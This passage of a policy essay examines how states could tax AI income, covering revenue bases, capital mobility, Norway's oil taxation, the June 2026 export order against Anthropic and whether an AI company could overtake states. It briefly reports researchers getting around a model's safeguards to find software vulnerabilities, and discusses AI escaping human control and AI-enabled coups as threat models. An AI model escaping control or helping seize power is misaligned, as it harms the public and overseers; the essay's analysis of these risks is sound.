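Both of the obvious measures have drawbacks. Labour's share covers the whole economy, but statisticians revise it for years and disagree about how to count the income of the self-employed. Profits appear in company accounts sooner, but a company that spends everything on new data centres may report very little profit while becoming enormously valuable. Lags in the figures also matter more when growth is fast. In the earlier example, AI income starts at 10% of national income and doubles every year, so its share reaches 18% after one year, 31% after two and 47% after three. If the trigger is 20% and officials check once a year, using figures that are a year old, the tax begins only after three years. A rate that rises gradually from the start would avoid some of this delay and give owners less reason to fight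 over a single statistic.

The greater danger is repeal. In 2010, Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018, but postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019 before it had raised any money. Companies and unions had years to campaign against a tax from which nobody yet benefited. AI owners would have the same opportunity and more money. A trigger law might last longer if it charged a very low rate immediately and paid the proceeds to everyone, since voters would then have something to lose. A low early rate would also force officials to build the collection system, and companies to bring their lawsuits, while the sums were still small.

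### Using AI inside government

Governments could also work faster by using AI to draft bills, estimate revenue, search company accounts for hidden profits and find people missing from a payment list. This would mostly help them carry out decisions. It would do less to help them reach decisions, because better drafting would not have settled the American argument of 2020 or stopped Hungary from using its veto.

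If a four-year delay consists of three years of bargaining and one year of technical work, and AI does the technical work ten times faster, the delay falls only to 3.1 years. If AI income doubles every year, its owners' income would grow to about 8.6 times its starting level during the delay, instead of 16 times. That is a significant improvement, but companies would also use AI to look for loopholes and lobby. Officials might also have to draft the tax using AI supplied by the companies being taxed.

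Speed also creates work for whoever checks the results. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A government could not so easily correct a similar mistake with people's incomes. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used a crude automated calculation rather than AI, the government unlawfully demanded repayments from more than 400,000 welfare recipients before it abandoned the method in 2019.

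### How to tell whether a state is keeping pace

States already tax some AI income under existing law. When an AI company's taxable profits double, so does its corporation tax. The best evidence that a state was keeping pace would therefore be that its revenue from AI income grew at least as fast as that income for several years. Passing one bill would not show this, because owners might avoid the tax or a later legislature might weaken it. A state that was losing its wage taxes would need to take a growing share of AI income.

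Such figures take years to collect, and legislators need an earlier measure. They could check whether a new tax starts raising money before AI income doubles from its level when the bill was introduced. If AI income doubles every year, Sanders's fund would have to start receiving shares by June 2027 to pass this test, and his bill is still in committee. A government's ability to pay everyone would be easier to test. It could send everyone a small sum and count how many people had received it a month later, including people who had never filed a tax return.

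## Can a state collect tax on AI income when wages have shrunk?

Even if a state passes its laws in time, it still needs something to tax. Rich countries built their tax systems around wages, and employers collect much of the tax by withholding it from pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that withheld taxes, which come mostly out of wages, brought in $2.2 trillion of the American government's $3.3 trillion in receipts between October 2025 and April 2026. If a firm replaced its staff with AI, the state could no longer tax their wages or rely on the firm to withhold the tax.

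### What rich states tax now

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) breaks down the revenue of all levels of government in 2023:

| Source | Share of US tax revenue | Share in the average OECD country |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0% | 23.7% |
| Social security contributions | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 16.6% | 31.3% |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 11.9% |
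| Property taxes | 11.3% | 5.1% |

Personal income tax also falls on dividends, rents and pensions, but OECD (2025) estimates for 29 countries show that wages were its largest source in all of them and supplied 60–80% of it in 15. Capital income supplied 10% or more in only eight. If 60–80% is typical, wages directly provide around 40–45% of all tax revenue in an average OECD country and about half in the United States. OECD (2025) also reports that the share of personal income tax from wages fell in most of these countries between 2011 and 2023, while the shares from capital and self-employment rose.

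The average OECD country would need to collect more than four times as much corporate tax to replace everything it now gets from taxing wages. Growing profits would supply some of this without any new law, but probably not enough. Most OECD countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so they lose revenue when income moves from workers' pay to company profits. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated six scenarios for an average OECD country in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Over ten years, revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower. The decline reached 28% once they counted modest support for displaced workers. They don't present these figures as predictions.

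### From wages to spending to machines

Korinek and Lockwood divide the coming change into two stages. In the first, human work earns little, but people still consume most of the output that isn't invested. In the second, AI systems also use most of the resources.

Labour taxes fail first, and they would fall short long before wages reached zero. The most they can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much people cut their hours when tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a state can raise up to 46% of output from wages at a capital share of 40%, but only 9.5% at a capital share of 90%. American taxes of all kinds come to about 26% of output. With the same ε, a labour tax could not raise that much once the capital share passed 71%, even at the revenue-maximising rate, which would by then be 87%.

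Once wages have shrunk, consumption taxes become the main source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people already hold. When wages disappear, the part that falls on wealth remains. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American taxes today, when consumption is about two thirds of income. If consumption fell to a third of income, the rate would have to be 75%.

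Rates that high encourage evasion. They also push people towards activities the state cannot tax, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on goods that people use alongside untaxed activities. If the consumption tax still cannot be set high enough, they would add a tax on capital income even in the first stage.

In the second stage, a consumption tax misses most of the economy because AI systems put nearly all the income into more machines. The state then has to tax the machines. Korinek and Lockwood treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, in which the state takes a fixed percentage of the machines each year for people to consume and leaves the rest to grow. Suppose $100 of machines become $120 in a year, after the AI systems have used what they need. If people value consumption next year at 96% of the same consumption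 today, the best rate in the basic model is 4%. People receive $4.80, and the stock of machines still grows by 15%. If people are less willing to accept low consumption now for high consumption later, the best rate rises to about 11%.

These rates look low only because they apply to the whole stock every year. A 4% tax takes $4.80 of the year's $20 gain, as much as an income tax of 24% would, and an 11% tax takes about two thirds of it. Existing corporate taxes could be a starting point, but they let companies deduct depreciation and interest to exempt the normal return on capital, the minimum return investors need to invest. The second-stage tax would have to cover that return too.

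### A dissent over how much has to change

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the economist Weinzierl (2025) finds these changes closer to existing practice. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly because taxes make an economic system legitimate to the people who live under it, and that they would have even more reason to do so once AI had made its owners enormously rich. In an economy of abundance, moderate rates would probably be enough.

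Weinzierl worries more about people who have lost their occupations, and doubts that a large UBI would help them much. He suggests negative tax rates, which would pay people extra for working, including at tasks that mean a lot to them but are unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact, political stability or daily structure. Some people would probably miss that structure, but a state that paid only those who worked would have to decide what counted as work.

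Weinzierl also asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting model assumes that they pay without explaining why, so it applies only while people control the state and the state can compel whoever runs the machines to pay.

He is probably right that taxing capital requires no new principle. But corporate tax supplies only about an eighth of revenue in the average OECD country, and it works only when companies report profits where the state can tax them.

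### When there is no profit to tax

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from that quarter, and American companies can also deduct past losses from later profits.

Some of the missing profit probably appears elsewhere. Anthropic's spending on computing is revenue for the companies that run data centres and make chips, and states can tax their profits. But those companies can deduct much of what they invest. If a company earns $10 billion and spends it all on equipment that it can deduct immediately, it reports no taxable profit, although it now owns $10 billion more in machines.

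Such deductions already affect American tax receipts. Corporate income tax receipts fell by 24% in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, which American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) attributes to a tax law that included larger deductions for certain investments. These receipts totalled $293 billion, or 6.5% of federal receipts, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

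A state could instead tax revenue, computing or shares. The rates in this table are only examples:

| Tax | What it would raise from Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 21% of operating profit | Nothing for the third quarter | Misses companies that reinvest everything |
| 3% of revenue | $510 million for the quarter | Falls on companies that are losing money |
| 5% of spending on computing | $50 million for each $1 billion spent | Discourages building, or drives it abroad |
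| 1% of the company's shares, once | $10 billion for each $1 trillion of market value | Provides cash only through dividends or sales |

The revenue tax is the easiest to calculate, but it would have nearly doubled Anthropic's loss, and the company might have raised its prices to cover it. The tax can also build up along the supply chain. If the chip maker, the data centre, the AI company and its business customer each pay 3% on their sales, the final buyer may bear all four taxes. VAT avoids this by giving firms credit for the tax they have paid to suppliers.

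Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax digital services or tokens (the units of text that models process) only when the final user is a consumer. They would mostly save taxes on computing hardware and robots for the second stage. Growiec and colleagues are more doubtful about token taxes. They expect software's share of income to fade, so they would tax hardware instead.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by the AI Futures Project under which companies would have to buy a permit before building robots or computing hardware. Companies could trade the permits, and the state would pay out the proceeds as a dividend to citizens. Because the state would collect the money before the machines started running, later losses and clever accounting would not reduce the amount.

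Shares suit a company that is growing quickly without making a profit, but a state that needs money for monthly payments might also have to charge a low tax on sales.

### Capital that can leave

A tax on machines encourages owners to build them elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor makes all new investments in the other, without having to move any existing machines.

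Suppose the investor starts with 1 unit of capital in each country, earns an interest rate r and reinvests everything in the low-tax country. After t years the total is 2e^(rt). The high-tax country still has 1 unit, so the low-tax country has 2e^(rt) − 1. It has twice as much as the high-tax country when t = (ln 1.5)/r, or about 0.41/r. At 5% interest this takes about eight years, and at 100% it takes about five months.

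This assumes that machines last for ever. If they lose a fraction δ of their value each year, and the investor doesn't replace the ones in the high-tax country, the time falls to ln 1.5 / (r + δ), where r is now the return after depreciation. Albrecht guessed that advanced AI hardware depreciates by perhaps 30% a year.

| Return after depreciation | Time if machines last for ever | Time if they lose 30% a year |
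|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 14 months |
| 20% | 2 years | 10 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 4 months |

The high-tax country loses only the growth in its tax base if its machines are durable, but with AI hardware the base itself shrinks. In the 14-month case, the country has lost about 30% of its machines by the time its rival has twice as many. A finance ministry might therefore have about a year to notice and respond, even if returns were no higher than they are today.

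Full automation would also let owners move production to more places. A factory today needs workers with the right skills, which is one reason tax havens with small populations have small economies. Trammell and Patel point out that a fully automated factory could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. Larger countries can now punish a haven with little harm to themselves, but if capital drove rapid growth, a haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

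For now, capital is less mobile than this. A data centre needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity. If British grid connections take until 2033, a company cannot move to Britain next year to escape a tax rise at home. A country with electricity to spare can charge for it. But Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water may lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction, including places offshore.

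A state can also tax owners where they live, wherever their machines are. Trammell and Patel observe that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. The state would still lose some revenue as owners emigrated, a risk California already faces with its billionaires, but moving a family is harder than building the next data centre elsewhere.

### The minimum tax and the American exemption

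Governments already have one agreement to limit competition over corporate tax rates. Under the global minimum tax, multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million a year are supposed to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in a tax haven, the parent company's home country can collect the other 10%, and if it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The haven can also collect the 10% itself, and has good reason to, because another government would otherwise get the money.

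In January 2026 more than 140 countries and territories agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the first two of these top-up taxes. The United States had objected to other governments taxing its companies' profits in third countries, and Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors. American groups still owe any top-up tax that a host country charges on profits made there. The United States also taxes their foreign profits under its own rules, which set a lower minimum rate and let a company average its tax rates across high-tax and low-tax countries.

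The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies outside China, so the cross-border rules no longer apply to much of the income from AI. Even without the exemption, the tax would have been a weak way to share that income. A company without profits owes nothing, and the rules exempt profits equal to a percentage of the value of a company's buildings and equipment, which will eventually be 5%. At that rate, a company with $100 billion of data centres in one country could earn $5 billion a year there without owing any top-up tax. Even if every owner paid 15% on all capital income, a country where capital income is 90% of national income would raise 13.5% of national income, less than half the cost of a transfer worth 30% of national income.

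The agreement led several low-tax countries to raise their rates. Under a future agreement on AI income, countries could likewise threaten to tax whatever a haven leaves untaxed, but the United States would need to take part.

### Countries without an AI company

Most countries would have to tax AI companies based somewhere else. Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their formula for the income a country's residents can spend. From machines and from AI services, residents receive (1 − τ)(1 − ζ)R, where R is the income these earn in the country, ζ is the fraction that belongs to foreigners, and τ is the tax rate. If foreigners own everything, ζ is 1 and this amount is zero at any tax rate, so residents have only wages and whatever the state pays them.

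Suppose a country's economy produces 100, of which 20 goes to wages, 30 to the owners of local machines and 50 to the owners of AI services. Foreigners own half of the machines and 90% of the AI services. Residents therefore receive 20 in wages, 15 from machines and 5 from AI services, or 40 in all, while 60 goes abroad. A one-third tax on residents' income raises about 13. The same tax on everything the economy produces would raise about 33, but the state would have to collect it from foreigners too.

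The state can tax some of the income that goes abroad. The machines are on its territory, so it can tax the 15 they earn for foreign owners, at least until those owners stop investing there. The AI services may run in a data centre on another continent, and the state usually cannot tax profits that a company earns without a local presence. But it can tax the purchase, and a 20% tax on the 50 that residents and local firms spend on AI services would raise 10. Customers would pay some of this, because the foreign company could raise its prices.

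Poorer countries have some practice with this kind of tax. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, low- and middle-income countries get more than half their tax revenue, on average, from goods and services. But low-income countries collect only 13% of national output in total taxes, compared with 31% in high-income countries. People who have lost their wages also buy less. Ieong and colleagues add that AI may benefit a country's residents through lower prices or free services, which give the state nothing to tax.

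Small countries may also be afraid to tax American AI companies. Canada planned to collect a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada withdrew the tax within days, just before the first payments were due. If a rich country with a capable tax office could not keep a 3% tax, poorer ones would probably struggle to impose a much larger one on American AI companies.

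Land and electricity are easier to tax because a foreign owner can't take land away and utilities already meter electricity. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5% of world income, and a state can't collect more from land than the land earns. Growiec and colleagues mention another approach, in which companies would contribute shares to a public fund according to their sales in each country. People in a country without AI companies would then have a claim on the owners' future income, but only if the companies' home governments allowed it.

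### How Norway taxed its oil

Norway is the best example of a state collecting a very large share of a new kind of income from powerful foreign companies. It claimed the seabed off its coast in 1963 and issued its first exploration licences in 1965, on terms meant to attract investors. In late 1969 the American company Phillips Petroleum discovered Ekofisk, a giant oil field in the North Sea. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, which took large stakes in later fields.

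Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and the companies stood to make far more than anyone had expected when they invested. In 1975 Norway's parliament added a special tax of 25% to the ordinary corporate tax of about 51%. The companies objected because they had invested under the old terms. The law gave them an extra deduction for investment, but it also let officials set the price of oil for tax purposes, so that a company could not hide profits by selling oil cheaply to its own subsidiary abroad. The companies stayed, and ConocoPhillips, the successor to Phillips, still operates the Ekofisk field.

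Norway's government spent much of its early oil revenue at home. Parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996, nearly 27 years after the discovery of oil. The fund invests abroad. Under current guidelines, the government should spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, which is the expected return after inflation.

Norway now taxes oil profits at a total rate of 78%. From $100 of profit, the ordinary corporate tax takes $22, and a special tax of 71.8% takes $56 of the remaining $78. Since 2022 companies have been able to deduct investments from the special tax immediately, and the state pays them the tax value of any losses, so it bears much of the cost when a well fails. Corporate taxes supplied 28.8% of Norway's tax revenue in 2023, compared with an OECD average of 11.9%. Revenue from these taxes can fall quickly, and in 2024 it dropped by the equivalent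 of 2.2% of national output.

Other states could copy several parts of this approach. Norway settled who owned the seabed before anyone knew what it was worth, took shares as well as taxes, and raised its tax when the companies already had too much invested to leave. A tax office could also adapt Norway's official oil price to AI by setting a standard price for an hour of computing. This would stop a company from shifting profits abroad by overpaying a foreign subsidiary for the use of its chips.

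Phillips could refuse to drill, but it could not move the Ekofisk oil field to another country, and any oil that Norway had not yet taxed was still under the sea. Norway could therefore wait six years to introduce its special tax without losing the chance to tax that oil. If AI income doubled every year, AI owners would be earning 64 times as much after a six-year wait, and by then they could have built most of their new machines in other countries.

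Oil from a good field also sells for far more than it costs to produce, so Norway's 78% tax still leaves companies enough profit to make drilling worthwhile. An AI company with few rivals might earn similarly high profits, which Korinek and Lockwood would tax heavily, but strong competition could remove them. If the United States had applied a Norwegian-style tax to Anthropic's third quarter, at a rate of 50% and with full refunds for losses, the government would have owed the company about $284 million.

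For AI, the closest equivalents to a country's seabed resources are its electricity and its customers, because companies need them and the government controls access to them. The government can ask for the most when a company has committed itself to the country but has not yet installed its next generation of chips elsewhere.

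## Could a company overtake a state?

A finance ministry can bargain hard over electricity and customers only while the company still has to obey the law. People who predict that an AI company will overtake states may mean that it will earn more than a government collects, that it will be able to build and invent more than everyone else, or that it will be free to ignore orders. A company can do one of these without the others. Walmart takes in roughly $700 billion a year, more than most governments collect, and still has to pay the legal minimum wage. A state can tax a company only if the company has to obey it, so income and productive power matter here mainly because they might let the company stop obeying.

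### How soon revenue could match a government's

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. 24/7 Wall St.'s *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped $7.4 trillion* (2026) puts the American government's receipts for the fiscal year at $5.4 trillion, or about $1.35 trillion a quarter, which is 79 times Anthropic's quarterly revenue. If Anthropic's revenue grows at a constant rate g each quarter and government receipts stay the same, the company's revenue matches them after ln 79 / ln(1 + g) quarters.

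| Growth per quarter | Revenue after a year | Time to match federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 4.7 times as large | 2.8 years |
| 25% | 2.4 times | 4.9 years |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 11.5 years |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 22 years |

The top row assumes that the company keeps up its latest growth rate for almost three years, which seems unlikely. Quarterly growth has just fallen to about a third of what it was. If it kept falling to a third of its previous rate every quarter, revenue would level off at around $21 billion a quarter, less than 2% of federal receipts. Receipts also grow, and were $5.2 trillion a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). If they kept rising by 4% a year, a company growing by 10% a quarter would need about 13 years to catch up.

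Even a company that caught up would not have a government's power, because it would have to spend most of its revenue on staying in business. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were slightly higher than its revenue. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the present rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its customers can also leave, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

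A government collects its income by law and can spend more than it collects. Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports a one-year deficit of $1.99 trillion, which is 29 times Anthropic's annual revenue, and more than $40 trillion of outstanding debt. A company with $5.4 trillion of revenue would also add to the government's income. If half of that revenue were taxable profit, the present 21% corporate tax rate would raise about $570 billion a year, provided the government could still make the company pay.

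Some smaller states already have less income than the largest AI companies. Kenya collects roughly $20 billion a year in tax, less than a third of what Anthropic earns in a year at its current rate. The Kenyan government could still block the company's services in Kenya.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A sufficiently productive economy might outgrow every state without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than the others.

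Until now, growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate stay the same size relative to each other for ever. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. In his model, a country's output is

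Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is k times Y, so an economy that is twice as big grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year at first, while everyone else together has 40% and grows by 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share |
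|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output two months later, so something would have to slow growth before then. The argument requires only a period of very fast growth, with output doubling every couple of years or faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

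The leader also has to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a single economy. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (This has to mean an eightfold rise relative to everyone else's output, since a quarter of the world cannot grow eightfold.) No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would reduce output. But even if everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the total, and threatening to break off trade might be enough to win it good terms.

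Copying is a more serious obstacle. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or steal it, as Japan and China did to catch up with richer countries. American AI companies would also have good reason to help the followers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, who might then build the first generations of advanced robots. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

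A lead might also be temporary, since others could catch up once technology reached its limits. But the leader could make it permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Most of the sun's energy is available only there, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth.

### When the leader is a company

Davidson applies the same reasoning to a single company. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's computing power. This would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour for some months or years. Before a rival caught up, it would have to build more physical capital than everyone else owns, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion.

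He imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months left. If the machines can copy themselves every month, their value doubles nine times, to $512 trillion. But he had estimated that machines would take about a year to double just after AI reached human level. At that speed, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He has since become less sceptical, because AI that had already been improving itself for some time might design machines that double much faster. He still calls the outcome plausible but unlikely.

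Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is close to Davidson's starting stake, but it is future spending, and much of it is for computing capacity, which cannot build factories. No company has a monopoly, either. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leaders, and they would be competing for each other's customers.

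A company might find it easier than a country to stop others from copying its technology, because it can decide what to sell and to whom. But it would also have a government above it. In discussing countries, Davidson considers the worry that 51% of a successful economy might break away and outgrow the other 49%, and he replies that the country's government could prevent this. A company trying to outgrow the world would be this kind of breakaway group, and its government would have strong security reasons to step in.

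An ordinary tax might stop the company from passing everyone else. Suppose the government took a third of the company's new machines every month. The stock would then grow by two thirds a month instead of doubling, and after nine months the company would have $99 trillion, about a quarter of what everyone else owned at the start. If the government instead collected the tax once a year, the first payment would be due three months after the company had passed everyone else. If its machines were still doubling every month, the company would by then owe about $1,365 trillion, more than three times what everyone else owned at the start, and the government might be unable to collect it.

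### What a company cannot run without

An AI company needs chips, electricity, land and people willing to honour its contracts. States have some control over all of these. A utility can cut off a data centre in minutes, and a planning authority can refuse permission to build one. Courts enforce the company's contracts with suppliers and customers. If a government declared those contracts void, $895 billion of commitments would be worth very little to either side.

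Cutting off a company's supply of new chips would take longer to hurt it, because it could keep running the ones it has. But chips lose value quickly, and no company makes its own from start to finish. The most advanced ones come largely from Taiwan, whose factories depend on Dutch machines. A company that wanted to defy Washington would therefore need the cooperation of other governments. Forethought has similarly argued that other countries might restrain a national AI project by threatening to withhold essential parts for making chips.

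Companies can reduce this dependence. Anthropic, for example, is building its own infrastructure to replace expensive short-term contracts. This protects it from its suppliers' prices, but the buildings still stand on some state's territory, and most draw power from a grid. To escape government control, a company would probably need its own power stations, chip factories and repair robots, all in a place no government could reach.

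### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government used its control over exports against Anthropic. Relations were already bad. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic went to court.

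On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got around some of Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. According to David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

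In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying but disagreed. It argued that the technique had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

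The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on regulations that count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these rules, officials can impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect, as they had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. They had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It isn't clear that using a model over the internet is an export, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also treats the regulations as a strained fit.

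Two weeks after the letter, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this work.

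In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, without waiting for a letter. The government approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress sees this as effectively licensing. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

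The episode is good evidence that the American government can still command a leading AI company. The government needed no new law or court ruling, and Anthropic complied within an evening. The company had been willing to refuse requests, but it obeyed an order. It also had a lot to lose from a long fight. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) notes that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The risk that the government might switch off its products at any time would have deterred buyers.

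Using this power also had drawbacks for the government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that it signalled to foreign customers that they should not build their future on American AI, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly for this reason. Such an order would be an awkward way to enforce a tax, because a model that nobody can use earns no income to share. The threat would work only if the company believed the government would accept losing that income.

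### What a stronger company could refuse

Anthropic obeyed at a time when it needed customers, investors, suppliers and foreign staff. A company that no longer needed them might not, and we cannot tell from the events of June what it would do. The order was also narrower than it looked, because Anthropic said it covered foreign nationals, so American employees could apparently keep using the models internally. A company on the path that Davidson describes would gain most from using its models internally to design better AI and better machines. A ban on sales might slow that work by cutting the company's revenue, but would not stop it.

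Timing also helped the government, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. If hospitals, banks and the tax office had relied on it for years, withdrawing it in an evening might have hurt the government more than the company. Davidson expects a company with a monopoly to seek this kind of dependence as protection against regulators.

At the extreme, a company's leaders might try to take over the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) concludes that a small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It considers heads of state and military officials as much of a risk as company executives. It recommends that developers make their systems refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check whose interests those systems serve, and share powerful AI with several independent institutions. It also recommends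 that governments supervise the leading companies more closely, buy critical systems from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person directs too much of the military's AI.

Buying AI from several suppliers would also help a government collect tax, because it could cut off one company and still function. This would cost more than using the best model for everything, and a finance ministry looking for savings might not see the benefit until it needed to threaten a supplier with the loss of its contract.

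### A company that did overtake states

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading monopoly with a royal charter. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. In 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army by common estimates. It had more revenue and a stronger army than most Indian rulers, and none of them could control it.

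The British Parliament could control the East India Company, though it took a long time to do so fully. In 1767 it made the Company pay the state £400,000 a year out of its new wealth. Famine struck Bengal two years later and killed millions, while the Company went on collecting taxes. By 1772 the Company had run out of money and asked the government for help. Parliament approved a loan of £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and military affairs.

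The Company had supporters in Parliament, where many members owned its shares. When the government proposed in 1783 to hand control of the Company to commissioners, the Company campaigned against the bill, the king pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and both the bill and the government fell. The India Act of 1784 was a compromise under which a board of ministers supervised the Company's political and military affairs, while the Company kept its trade and most of its appointments. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. In 1857 a rebellion began among the Company's Indian soldiers, and the following year Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

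Parliament won because the Company depended on London. Its directors, shareholders, lenders and main warehouses were there, it needed Parliament to renew its charter, and its army was months away by sea. An American AI company depends on the United States in much the same way, and many of its data centres are there too. But the Company also ran out of money and then lost the loyalty of its soldiers. A company with automated factories and machines that followed its orders might avoid both problems.

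A fast-growing AI company would leave a government less time to act than the East India Company did. Parliament passed the Regulating Act eight years after the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the Crown took over from the company 85 years after that. If an AI company's income doubled every year, it would be 256 times as large after eight years.

Parliament's victory did little for the people the Company had ruled. The act of 1833 guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes, which they received until the 1870s. A government that brings an AI company under control may likewise share the income only with its own voters, or protect the owners at other people's expense. Countries without an AI company are closer to Bengal's position than Britain's. They might have to rely on the company's home government to restrain it, and in 1773 the British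 government was at least as concerned about its loan to the Company as about Bengal.

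## Would the payments last once people's labour has no value?

Indian taxpayers went on paying the East India Company's shareholders for about forty years after the Company stopped trading. An Act of Parliament backed those payments, and the shareholders had friends in the House of Commons. People who lived on AI income would need their payments to last much longer, and they could not go on strike if someone stopped the payments.

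### When it pays to keep a promise

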